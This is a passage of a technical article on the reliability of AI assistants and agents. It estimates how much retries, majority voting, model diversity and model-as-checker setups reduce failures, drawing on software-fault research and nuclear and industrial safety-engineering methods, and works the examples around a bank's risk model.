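Newer models succeed more often, but it's less clear that they behave more consistently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model attempted each task five times. The tasks were the 26 from τ-bench without known errors and 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it, so outcomes might vary more in normal use.

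Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as the average of (2(1 − p) − 1)² over the tasks, where p is a task's failure rate. The value is 1 for a task that the agent always solves or always fails, and 0 for a task it solves half the time. They treat a low score as a weakness, which it is for someone who runs the agent once. But a low score could be useful to an operator who can reliably detect failures, because retries help only on tasks with mixed results.

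Results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggest that retries may be becoming less useful. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a set of tasks based on scientific software, Astra had mixed results across three attempts on 8 of 85 tasks, compared with 29 for a Kimi model and 33 for a Gemini model. In one group of tasks in DMAIC-Bench, Astra's results never varied across three attempts. If most of a model's remaining failures are repeatable, its average failure rate can fall while its second-failure probability rises, making a retry less useful than it was with the previous model.

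Two benchmarks with three attempts each are weak evidence for a trend, and a third has a more ordinary result. *OptionWorld* (2026) tested six systems, including Astra, three times each as personal assistants in simulated situations that unfold over a long period. Of 2,096 failures, 64.8 per cent were on targets that the same system missed in all three runs. Two retries would therefore have fixed about 35 per cent of the failures, close to what the Python repair agent achieved with one retry.

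Testing each task only three times also overstates how many failures are permanent. A task that fails on 60 per cent of attempts will fail three times in a row about 22 per cent of the time, and will then look the same as one that always fails. Some of the 64.8 per cent would probably have succeeded on a fourth or tenth attempt. Finding out how many would require running those tasks again.

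## Does running several copies or several different models earn more credit?

A retry starts only after something detects a failure. An operator can instead run several copies from the start and compare their answers, and a risk model may then include redundancy credit for the extra copies. The right amount of credit depends on how differently the copies behave on the same request.

Running two copies with the same seed and reproducible arithmetic earns no credit for protecting against wrong answers, because both copies write the same text, much as Gray's lockstep processors hit the same programming fault together. The second copy helps only if the first one's server breaks down.

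### Voting among new draws

If each copy gets a new seed, the answers can differ and the bank can take a majority vote. Suppose it asks the assistant three times whether a customer qualifies for the higher interest rate, and the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". The vote is wrong if all three answers are wrong, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The total is

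3p² − 2p³

When p(x) is 0.1, the vote is wrong 0.1 + 2.7 = 2.8 per cent of the time. When p(x) is 0.6, it is wrong 21.6 + 43.2 = 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a single answer. The last column of the table shows how often all three answers are wrong, which is the failure rate of up to three attempts with a perfect detector.

| One answer wrong | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 5 wrong | All 3 wrong |
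|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 21.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Extra votes lower the failure rate of a request that fails less than half the time and raise it for one that fails more than half the time. Voting therefore has a similar effect to lowering the temperature. With three votes, Anna's request from the earlier example fails 35 per cent of the time instead of 40, Ben's fails 65 per cent instead of 60, and their average failure rate stays at 50.

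Retrying with a perfect detector beats voting wherever the model is sometimes right, because retrying needs only one right answer and a vote of three needs two. Voting needs no detector, since it compares the answers with one another, but it works only if right answers are more common than any one wrong answer.

Correct answers need not be a majority to win a vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30 per cent of the time but whose wrong answers scatter. Suppose the assistant has to calculate an amount, and the other 70 per cent of its answers fall evenly on seven wrong amounts. With three draws, the right amount gets a majority about 22 per cent of the time and a wrong amount about 20 per cent; otherwise all three differ. With 40 draws, the right amount typically gets about 12 votes and each wrong one about 4. But if a single wrong amount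 attracted 40 per cent of the answers, more draws would make it more likely to win.

Voting also requires software that can detect when two answers are the same. That is easy for amounts and multiple-choice options. Two correct emails to a customer will rarely match word for word, so voting on emails requires a judge to decide whether they mean the same thing, and the judge can be wrong.

For a whole service, the modeller has to average 3p² − 2p³ over the requests. The three services from the section on retries all fail on 10 per cent of first attempts. Voting among three answers lowers the failure rate to 2.8 per cent for the service whose requests are all equally hard, and to 5.8 per cent for the mixed service. The rate stays at 10 per cent for the service where a tenth of requests always fail.

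### What voting gains on recent models

Self-consistency means sampling several answers from a model and choosing the most common one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that, with 40 answers to each problem, it raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an early Google model, from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent on school maths problems. The guide adds that accuracy rises steadily with the number of answers, but that is true only while the right answer is the most common one.

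Voting among several answers from the same model helps newer models much less. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the gains level off early and that accuracy sometimes falls when the number of answers is large. Its explanation is that voting was designed for models whose answers varied a lot, whereas current models solve many of the same problems reliably in one pass.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the admission test for American law schools. GPT-5 answered 97.4 per cent of an official test's 77 questions correctly, both with one attempt and with a vote among five. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of its answers and turned no correct answer into a wrong one, a gain of 1.7 percentage points. The leading models gave the same answer all five times on 89 to 95 per cent of these questions, and when they missed a question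 they typically chose the same wrong option every time, which voting cannot correct.

Small models gained more, between 3.9 and 4.9 points, but voting changed many of their answers for better and for worse. For one of them, it corrected 98 wrong answers and made 58 right answers wrong. An operator who looks only at the net gain of 40 would miss that some customers now get a wrong answer when they would have got a right one.

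On hard questions, voting can do harm more often than good. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two families of small models on 198 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and found that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 per cent of them for one family and 65.7 per cent for the other. Average accuracy need not fall, because voting can cut a 10 per cent chance to almost nothing on one question and raise a 70 per cent chance to near certainty on another.

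It would help to know beforehand which questions to vote on. An ideal rule that chose the best number of answers for each question would have beaten a single answer by 14 to 17 points, though that estimate shrinks on questions not used to set the rule. Two practical rules, one based on how much the answers agreed and the other on how uncertain the model's probabilities were, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points compared with always taking 64 votes. A third, based on the gap between the leading tokens' probabilities at the answer, also failed.

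*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) gives a similar explanation. Taking fewer samples doesn't fix a vote whose most likely winner is wrong, so the operator's first decision is whether to vote at all. The study's best rule skipped the vote on 59 to 100 per cent of prompts for Qwen models and 10 to 58 per cent for Gemma models.

Agents also gain little from repeated runs. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that a vote among three runs added 0 to 2 points, compared with the 5 to 17 points that early work found for votes among single replies. An early wrong action commits an agent to a wrong path, so its final answers can be wrong in the same way in every run.

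Agreement was more useful as a filter. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for three of the four models, but left 38 to 46 per cent of the questions unanswered. For GPT-5, requiring five runs to agree gave 90.2 per cent accuracy on the 48 per cent of questions where they did. Almost one in ten of its unanimous answers was therefore wrong, and further runs, however many, would probably not expose many of these errors.

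### The same request in other words

A new seed changes only the random draws. The operator can also change the input, a technique called data diversity, which can get a program past a Bohrbug. In *Data Diversity*, Ammann and Knight (1986) proposed running one program on several logically equivalent inputs, then choosing an output by a vote or an acceptance test.

Suppose the assistant always misunderstands 30 per cent of the ways a customer can phrase a certain request and always understands the rest. If a customer happens to choose a bad phrasing, p(x) is 1 and new seeds do not help. Rewording the request turns this persistent failure into a varying one. If the harness puts the request in three randomly chosen phrasings, all three fail 2.7 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among them fails 21.6 per cent of the time. If the assistant misunderstood 60 per cent of the phrasings, a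 vote would again fail more often than a single phrasing.

The benefit depends heavily on the fault. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a test in which Ammann and Knight ran programs with known faults and, after each failure, tried again with a slightly different input. The second attempt failed between 0 and 99 per cent of the time for different faults, so the average would be a poor predictor of how often a retry would fail for a new fault.

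Rewording a request can also change its meaning. Shifting a sensor reading by a thousandth leaves the problem almost unchanged, and ordinary code can safely shuffle the options of a multiple-choice question. But a language model that rewrites "move 50 from savings" may change what is being requested, and the copies will then answer different questions. Rewording also can't help when the assistant lacks the knowledge or ability to answer, whatever the wording.

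Data diversity can also detect errors. Knight, Ammann and Santos, in *The Effectiveness of Data Diversity As An Error Detection*, compared a program's outputs on related inputs and treated an unexpected difference as a sign of error. The bank could do this by asking a question in two phrasings and passing the customer to a member of staff when the answers conflict. The check misses a mistake that appears in both answers.

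### Programs by different teams

For software, the next step up in diversity is to run programs written by separate teams, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. In this method, called N-version programming, a vote picks the output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and says cost was a major obstacle. Language models have made programs cheap to write, and people have begun experimenting with the method again.

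The best-known test is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave one specification to 9 students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California, who each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each of the 27 programs had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

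Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight failed at once. Every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so contact between students can't easily explain the result.

Some teams made the same mistake. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. One of these programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 failures coincided with failures of the first. Other shared mistakes seldom caused joint failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds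 the numbers, but this made programs fail together only eight times.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found that programs written by AI agents failed together about four times as often as they would if their failures were independent. That is less than the factor of ten Knight and Leveson found for programs written by students, but the two experiments had different numbers of programs and different failure rates, so the comparison doesn't show that agents make more varied mistakes than students.

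The extra programs improved reliability even though some failed together. Knight and Leveson later combined their programs into groups of three and found that a majority failed in 0.004 per cent of cases on average, compared with 0.07 per cent for a single program. This is an improvement by a factor of about 18, but the factor would have been over 600 if the failures had been independent.

### The dispute over the experiment

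The result drew sharp criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avižienis and his former students. Avižienis had helped develop N-version programming and later led the work on the taxonomy of faults, errors and failures. The critics argued that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" rather than proper N-version programming, because the programmers were inexperienced, the problem was small, and the testing was too light. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

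Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments, wherever the critics had published a failure rate. They also pointed out that the main study cited against them had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. Faults that look unrelated can make two programs fail on the same input, so a count of identical faults does not show how well a vote between programs would work.

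Their reply compares several experiments, three of which reported both of the rates needed here:

| Experiment | Programs | Test cases | One program fails | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 0.004% |
| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Kelly | 18 | 100 | 27% | 20% |

Knight and Leveson acknowledge that Kelly's 100 cases may have been chosen for their difficulty. The NASA experiment is the most informative, because its programmers followed a method close to the one the critics recommended. According to its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the usefulness of redundancy depends on the degree to which design faults cause independent failures. NASA's team also rejected the assumption that failures are independent. In its experiment, a majority of three versions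 failed about twice as often as independence predicts, compared with 30 to 40 times as often in Knight and Leveson's.

Knight and Leveson were therefore right on the narrow question. The critics could still be right that a better process reduces dependence, but three experiments on different tasks can't settle that. One reason to doubt it is a study Knight and Leveson cite, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind joint failures, perhaps because people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

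One disagreement was about what counts as a failure. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, objected that a vote gives a wrong result only if several programs produce similar wrong outputs, since programs that are wrong in different ways form no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system without an output has still failed, which is how Eckhardt and Lee counted failures in flight control. Joseph's view fits systems that can stop safely. Swedish railways ran two programs for their signalling and turned the lights red when the results differed, which stopped trains but did not endanger them.

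### Choosing methods that fail on different inputs

Knight and Leveson let differences between programs arise by chance. A project can also force them, for instance by requiring different programming languages. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to this case. If θ_A(x) is the chance that a program written by method A fails on input x, and θ_B(x) the same for method B, then the chance that one program of each kind both fail is

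E[θ_A × θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

This formula has the same form as the one for an assistant and its detector, and it applies equally well to two language models. The covariance is negative if one method does well where the other does badly. For two programs written by the same method, the covariance becomes the variance, which is Eckhardt and Lee's result.

Suppose half of the bank's requests are about loans and half about savings, and two models each fail on 10 per cent overall. If both fail on 18 per cent of loan requests and 2 per cent of savings requests, they fail together on 1.64 per cent of all requests. If the second model has the opposite strengths, they fail together on 0.36 per cent. If their failures were independent overall, the figure would be 1 per cent.

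A negative covariance is possible, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming one for a real system. Nor does a different method always help:

- The second model may be too weak. If model A fails on 10 per cent of every kind of request and model B on 50 per cent, two draws from A both fail 1 per cent of the time, but one from each both fail 5 per cent of the time.
- A vote can suffer even if all the models are equally good. Imagine three groups of requests, each 5 per cent of the total. Models A and B give the same wrong answer to the first group, B and C to the second, and A and C to the third. Each model is wrong on 10 per cent of requests, but the majority is wrong on 15 per cent.

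The second example is contrived, and experiments have generally found that systems with several programs are more reliable on average than single programs. But Littlewood and colleagues stress that this is only an average. In Knight and Leveson's data, some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average improvement doesn't guarantee that any particular group is more reliable than a single program.

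### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Two companies that train separate models resemble two teams that write separate programs, and the evidence is similar. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

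| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Suppose three models vote on a four-option question and exactly two are wrong. If those two each pick a wrong option independently and at random, they form a wrong majority a third of the time. Otherwise all three answers differ and the system can stop safely. At the rate of agreement on Helm, they form a wrong majority 60 per cent of the time.

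Errors sometimes overlap even between models that seem unrelated. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22 per cent of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two models. An operator who bought both for diversity would have gained almost nothing from the second.

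More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure was 74 per cent. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. On HuggingFace, a shared company added 7 points and a shared architecture added 8, while higher accuracy added 5.

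Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Good models agree often simply because they are often right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that each get 90 per cent of four-option questions right would agree on about 81 per cent of all the questions. If they agree on 90 per cent, the similarity measure is about 0.46, where 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions raised it only slightly, so difficulty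 doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Part of the overlap in errors could come from mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, every good model gives the same correct answer and is marked wrong, and such questions make up a growing share of apparent errors as models improve. Both studies also used multiple-choice tests and models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect for current models in open-ended work is uncertain.

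Models can become more alike in how they fail and still fail together less often than earlier models did. Suppose two models each fail on 20 per cent of requests and fail together on 8 per cent, while their successors each fail on 5 per cent and fail together on 3 per cent. The newer pair is safer, but adding the second model cuts failures by a factor of only 1.7, down from 2.5. Applying the old factor to the new pair would underestimate how often both models fail.

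Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas random rankings would have excluded 0.3 per cent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so shared errors account for only part of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that the 20 firms' rankings were far from independent.

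### One model checking another

The bank could have a second model check the first one's answers instead of taking a vote. Kim and colleagues tested the simplest form of this, in which the checker's own answers serve as the answer key. The checkers overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers wrong on questions they had missed. They often gave especially generous scores to models from their own company.

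Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. More similar models also tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, but on the multiple-choice version the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the Qwen model 41 per cent.

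Suppose the assistant is wrong on 10 per cent of requests, and a checker from another company would also get half of those wrong. If they give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of the cases where both are wrong, as on Helm, the checker misses 30 per cent of the assistant's errors, and 3 per cent of all requests end in an accepted error. The checker is still useful at that rate. The repeated mistakes on the LSAT suggest that a second copy of the assistant would miss nearly all the persistent errors.

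A checker that can replace answers as well as reject them may spoil right ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) compared three ways of overruling a majority answer on competition maths problems: more reasoning by the same model, programs that the system ran, and reasoning by another model. It counts "rescues", where a right answer replaces a wrong one, separately from "regressions", where a wrong answer replaces a right one. For example, one method might rescue 3 answers and spoil 1, while another rescues 12 and spoils 10. Both gain two answers, but a bank would prefer the first method because the second would give wrong answers to ten customers who had been getting right ones.

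Kim and colleagues recommend using known right answers to calibrate error rates for each pair of model and judge. For the bank, that means measuring how often the checker misses the assistant's own errors, not planted ones. If the checker approves 30 of 100 real errors, its miss rate is about 30 per cent, give or take 9 points. The bank has to start the count again when either model changes.

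## How should a risk model use the classification?

The bank can let its assistant retry, have several copies vote or add a checker, and its risk model needs an estimate of how much each safeguard reduces the risk. Engineers who design shutdown valves and reactor controls have made such estimates for decades. Some of their rules give no credit for a second copy of the same software, and others give a fixed amount. One set of formulas, written for human error, is equivalent to the retry formula.

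### Random and systematic failures

Engineers who follow IEC 61508 treat random hardware failures and systematic failures differently. Random hardware failures come from wear, and each device wears out independently, so engineers can calculate how often two will fail together. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification or design. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, link the standard's probability targets only to random hardware failures. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety* that systematic faults can't always be included in a reliability calculation, so designers have to avoid them through careful work and correct the ones they find.

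The standard classes all software failures as systematic, which gives a modeller no number for a software retry. An article in the ILO Encyclopaedia, based on a draft of the standard, lists both particular combinations of inputs and environmental conditions among the things that can make a systematic fault cause a failure. Faults that need a particular input are roughly Bohrbugs, and those that need an environmental condition are roughly Mandelbugs, so Grottke and Trivedi's distinction gives a modeller information about retries that the standard's classes leave out.

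Sampling failures fit neither of the standard's classes well. Each new seed gives a fresh draw, much as each device wears out separately, but every draw uses probabilities from the same trained model, just as two copies of a program share a design fault. Multiplying the attempts' failure probabilities, as for hardware, therefore overstates the benefit of retrying, though assuming no benefit would understate it.

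### A fixed share of common-cause failures

Hardware copies can fail together too, for instance when a flood reaches both pumps. Engineers commonly model this with the beta-factor, β, the share of a device's failures that have a common cause and so disable every copy. The IEC's (2010) guidance to the standard covers common causes related to hardware. Engineers usually estimate β by scoring a checklist of how well the copies are protected from shared causes.

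If each device fails with probability p, two copies both fail with a probability of about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at one in 1,000 and β at 5 per cent, the probability that both copies fail is about 51 in a million, compared with one in a million if they failed independently. The common cause accounts for 50 of the 51. The second copy cuts failures by a factor of about 20, not 1,000, and a third would reduce them very little further.

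A bank can run a language model thousands of times and count how often two attempts fail together, so it doesn't need a questionnaire to estimate that rate. Testing shutdown valves this way would be expensive, because they stick only once in 1,000 calls.

Engineers apply a stricter test when they combine several layers of protection. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* counts a layer as independent only if someone can demonstrate that it has no potential common-cause failure with any other layer in the calculation. Two attempts by the same model can't pass that test, though ordinary software that compares a transfer with the account balance might. A modeller should therefore account for retries in the assistant's own failure rate rather than count them as an independent layer.

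### Identical channels in nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, reviews reactor protection systems that consist of several redundant divisions. Its position in 2012, in the NRC's *BTP 7-19* (2012), was that software errors could defeat the redundancy that the hardware provides. In the current version, the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), identical copies of software in redundant divisions are one of the conditions that may make a system vulnerable to common-cause failure. An applicant can respond in several ways:

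- Show that parts of the system differ enough and share no resources, such as power supplies, memory or engineering tools, whose failure could disable them all.
- Test the system so thoroughly that no design defect can remain, which means every possible combination and sequence of inputs.
- Provide another way to do the job, such as manual controls, that is unlikely to fail from the same cause.
- Show that the plant stays within its safety limits even if the failure happens, or that the failure adds no significant risk.

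Exhaustive testing is impossible for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible requests of just 20 tokens.

An applicant can judge how much a common-cause failure matters by setting its probability to 1 and calculating how far the plant's risk rises. The NRC accepts a lower value only if a technical basis shows that enough other defences remain. The bank can use this method as a quick first step. It sets the second-failure probability to 1, so that retries get no credit for reducing risk. If the resulting risk is still acceptable, the bank does not need to measure the actual probability.

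The rule suits reactors, where the failure may never have happened and nobody can estimate its rate. A bank that sees hundreds of wrong answers a month has better evidence, which it would ignore by keeping the value at 1.

The guidance also requires reviewers to consider a system that acts wrongly as well as one that doesn't act. If part of the emergency cooling starts and the display falsely reports success, operators may take longer to understand the problem than if nothing had started. A bank has the same reason to count wrong answers separately from safe stops.

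The guidance also describes a method for scoring how diverse a system is. The NRC warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that an applicant shouldn't rely on it alone. Buying models from two companies is even weaker evidence of diversity, because such models often choose the same wrong option. According to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), regulators in different countries agree that plants need diversity but accept different ways of showing that a plant has dealt with common-cause failure.

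### Dependence levels for human error

Nuclear engineers also estimate how often a person who fails at one action will fail at the next, perhaps because the same confusing procedure covers both. One widely used method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, from Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. An analyst starts with m, the chance of failing at the second action if it doesn't depend on the first, then picks one of five levels of dependence by judging how closely the two actions are related in function, place and time.

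| Level of dependence | Chance of failing after a failure | Degree of dependence, a | Matching s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | m | 0 | infinitely large |
| Low | (1 + 19m)/20 | 1/20 | 19 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6m)/7 | 1/7 | 6 |
| High | (1 + m)/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas have the form

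a + (1 − a)m

where a runs from 0 to 1.

The last column of the table connects these levels to retries. If p(x) follows a beta distribution with mean m and spread s, the second-failure probability is (sm + 1)/(s + 1). This can be split into two terms:

1/(s + 1) + [s/(s + 1)] × m

Setting a = 1/(s + 1) gives a + (1 − a)m. When s is 19, a is 1/20 and the result is THERP's formula for low dependence. An s of 6 gives moderate dependence, and an s of 1 gives high dependence.

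For two attempts, the result doesn't even need the beta distribution. The second-failure probability is always m + Var(p)/m, whatever the distribution. Define a as

a = Var(p)/(m(1 − m))

Then Var(p)/m equals a(1 − m), and the sum is again a + (1 − a)m. The denominator, m(1 − m), is the largest variance p(x) can have with mean m, which occurs when every request either always fails or never does. So a ranges from 0, when all requests are equally hard, to 1, when all failures are persistent. A bank that has measured the spread of p(x) can calculate a instead of choosing a level by judgement.

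The factor by which one retry lowers the chance of failure depends on both m and a:

| One attempt fails | Zero | Low | Moderate | High | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 17 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 1 |

A retry can never reduce failures by a factor of more than 1/a. At high dependence, it at best halves the failures of a very reliable model. Even low dependence matters a great deal when failures are rare, because it limits the factor to 20 for a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts.

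### Where measured systems fall on the scale

Some results from earlier sections can be converted to the same scale. The agent that repaired Python programs failed on 40.3 per cent of first attempts, and its plain retries failed 70.2 per cent of the time. THERP's formula for high dependence, (1 + 0.403)/2, also gives 70.2 per cent, though the match is presumably a coincidence.

| System | Second attempt fails after a first failure | Degree of dependence |
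|---|---|---|
| Tandem spooler (Gray) | 0.8% | about 1% |
| Tandem operating system, repeated tasks (Lee and Iyer) | 30% | about 30% |
| Repair agent, Python bugs | 70% | 50% |
| gemini-3.5-flash, cockpit procedures | 58–79% | 29–64% |
| qwen3.7-max, cockpit procedures | 80–90% | 66–83% |

Both rows for Tandem assume that first failures were very rare, so the second-failure probability almost equals a. The language models mostly lie near or above THERP's high level, whereas Gray's spooler lies below its low level. Giving a language model the retry credit that Gray's data support would therefore be far too optimistic. Three systems and two kinds of task are too few to set a default for language models in general, but they make high dependence a more sensible provisional value than low.

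THERP's own values of 5, 14.3 and 50 per cent deserve little trust as defaults. Yang and Park write that the handbook gives no documented technical basis for them. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

Yang and Park tried to estimate a from student operators who started up a simulated reactor. If w people failed at the first action and j of them also failed at the next, their method gives

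a = (j − wm)/(w(1 − m))

For eight pairs of actions, the results ranged from 20 to 100 per cent. Each result rests on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and one of the 100 per cent values comes from a single student who failed at both actions. All eight pairs had at least one joint failure, so none showed zero dependence. The researchers call the analysis preliminary, and its main use here is the formula, which works equally well for a first attempt and a retry.

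THERP's formulas have a different problem when a system makes more than two attempts, because they depend only on the previous action. Suppose m is 10 per cent and dependence is high. The formula gives a failure rate of 55 per cent on every retry, however many attempts have already failed, so the probability that five attempts all fail is 0.9 per cent. Under the beta distribution, the failure rate rises with each failure, and that probability is 2.4 per cent.

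In human error, the first failure can also make the next one more likely, an effect that a fresh retry avoids. Analysts using IDHEAS, a newer NRC method, ask how a failure changes the context of the next action and recalculate that action's failure probability. A language model's retry in the same conversation is similar, and a modeller can't derive its failure rate from the spread of p(x).

### What the class of a failure adds

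The degree of dependence between attempts is always relative to the kind of retry. The classification helps a modeller work out which conditions a retry has to change before counting it as reducing risk.

| Cause of the failure | Closest class | What the retry has to change |
|---|---|---|
| The sampling routine drew an unlikely token | Heisenbug in Gray's sense | the seed |
| The server's load decided a near tie | Mandelbug | the load, or the arithmetic that depends on it |
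| The assistant made a false assumption earlier in the conversation | similar to an aging-related bug | the conversation history |
| A leak used up the server's memory | aging-related bug | the running program, by a restart |
| The model always misreads a certain phrasing | Bohrbug in effect | the wording or the model |
| The bank's list of interest rates is out of date | Bohrbug | the list |

The risk model should give no credit for a retry, a copy or a change of model when the outdated list causes the failure, because all of them would use that list. For the other causes, the modeller still has to find out how often the change works.

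The classes are also useful when measurements disagree with expectations. If a harness is supposed to use a new seed for each attempt but every failed request produces exactly the same words when retried, the harness is probably reusing the seed. If failures cluster in certain hours, the server or its data is a more likely cause than the model.

### Measuring the dependence

The bank can estimate both the average failure rate and the second-failure probability in one experiment:

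1. Write down what counts as an input, what counts as a failure and what a retry changes in the live system.
2. Draw many distinct requests at random from real use.
3. Run each request several times in the way the live system would retry it, with a new seed and, if that is the design, a clean conversation.
4. Judge every answer, including those that the detector accepted.
5. For each request with f failures in n runs, calculate f/n and f(f − 1)/(n(n − 1)).
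6. Average both quantities over the requests. The averages estimate E[p] and E[p²], and dividing E[p²] by E[p] gives the second-failure probability.

The second quantity in step 5 is the share of pairs of runs in which both runs failed. The n runs form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and in f(f − 1)/2 of them both runs failed. Two independent runs both fail with probability p(x)², so this share equals p(x)² on average, even when n is only 2.

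Squaring f/n would be simpler, but the result is too high on average. If a request fails 10 per cent of the time, p(x)² is 1 per cent. With two runs, the average of (f/n)² is 5.5 per cent, because one failure in two runs counts as a rate of 50 per cent. This error would lead a modeller to infer dependence in a service whose failures are independent.

Suppose the bank runs 200 requests five times each and gets these results:

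| Failures in 5 runs | Number of requests | Share of pairs that both failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The average failure rate is 7.3 per cent (73 failures in 1,000 runs). Multiplying each share in the last column by its number of requests and adding the results gives 8.6. Dividing by 200 gives 4.3 per cent for E[p²], compared with about 0.5 per cent if attempts were independent. The probability that a retry fails after a first failure is therefore 4.3/7.3, or 59 per cent, and the degree of dependence is 56 per cent, slightly above THERP's high level. One retry would cut failures by a factor of 1.7.

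In the same data, 5 of the 200 requests failed all five times, so five attempts would all fail about 2.5 per cent of the time. Estimating this rate for k attempts requires n to be at least k.

The estimate is less precise than it looks, because the 1,000 runs cover only 200 requests. Five of those requests contribute 5.0 of the total of 8.6, and another sample of 200 might have contained two such requests or nine. With the request as the unit of observation, the second-failure probability is roughly between 44 and 74 per cent. A cautious modeller would use the upper end, which lowers the retry factor from 1.7 to about 1.4. Any further runs should mostly use new requests.

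The bank needs much more evidence before its risk model assumes that retries cut failures by a factor of 100. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a retry fails at most 1 per cent of the time, the bank needs about 300 first failures whose retries all succeed. If the assistant fails on 1 per cent of first attempts, collecting 300 failures takes about 30,000 runs.

The bank has to repeat the experiment when the model, prompt, temperature or mix of requests changes. Unusual but important requests, such as large transfers, need their own sample, because a random sample of 200 may contain none.

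### 300 inputs or 300 runs

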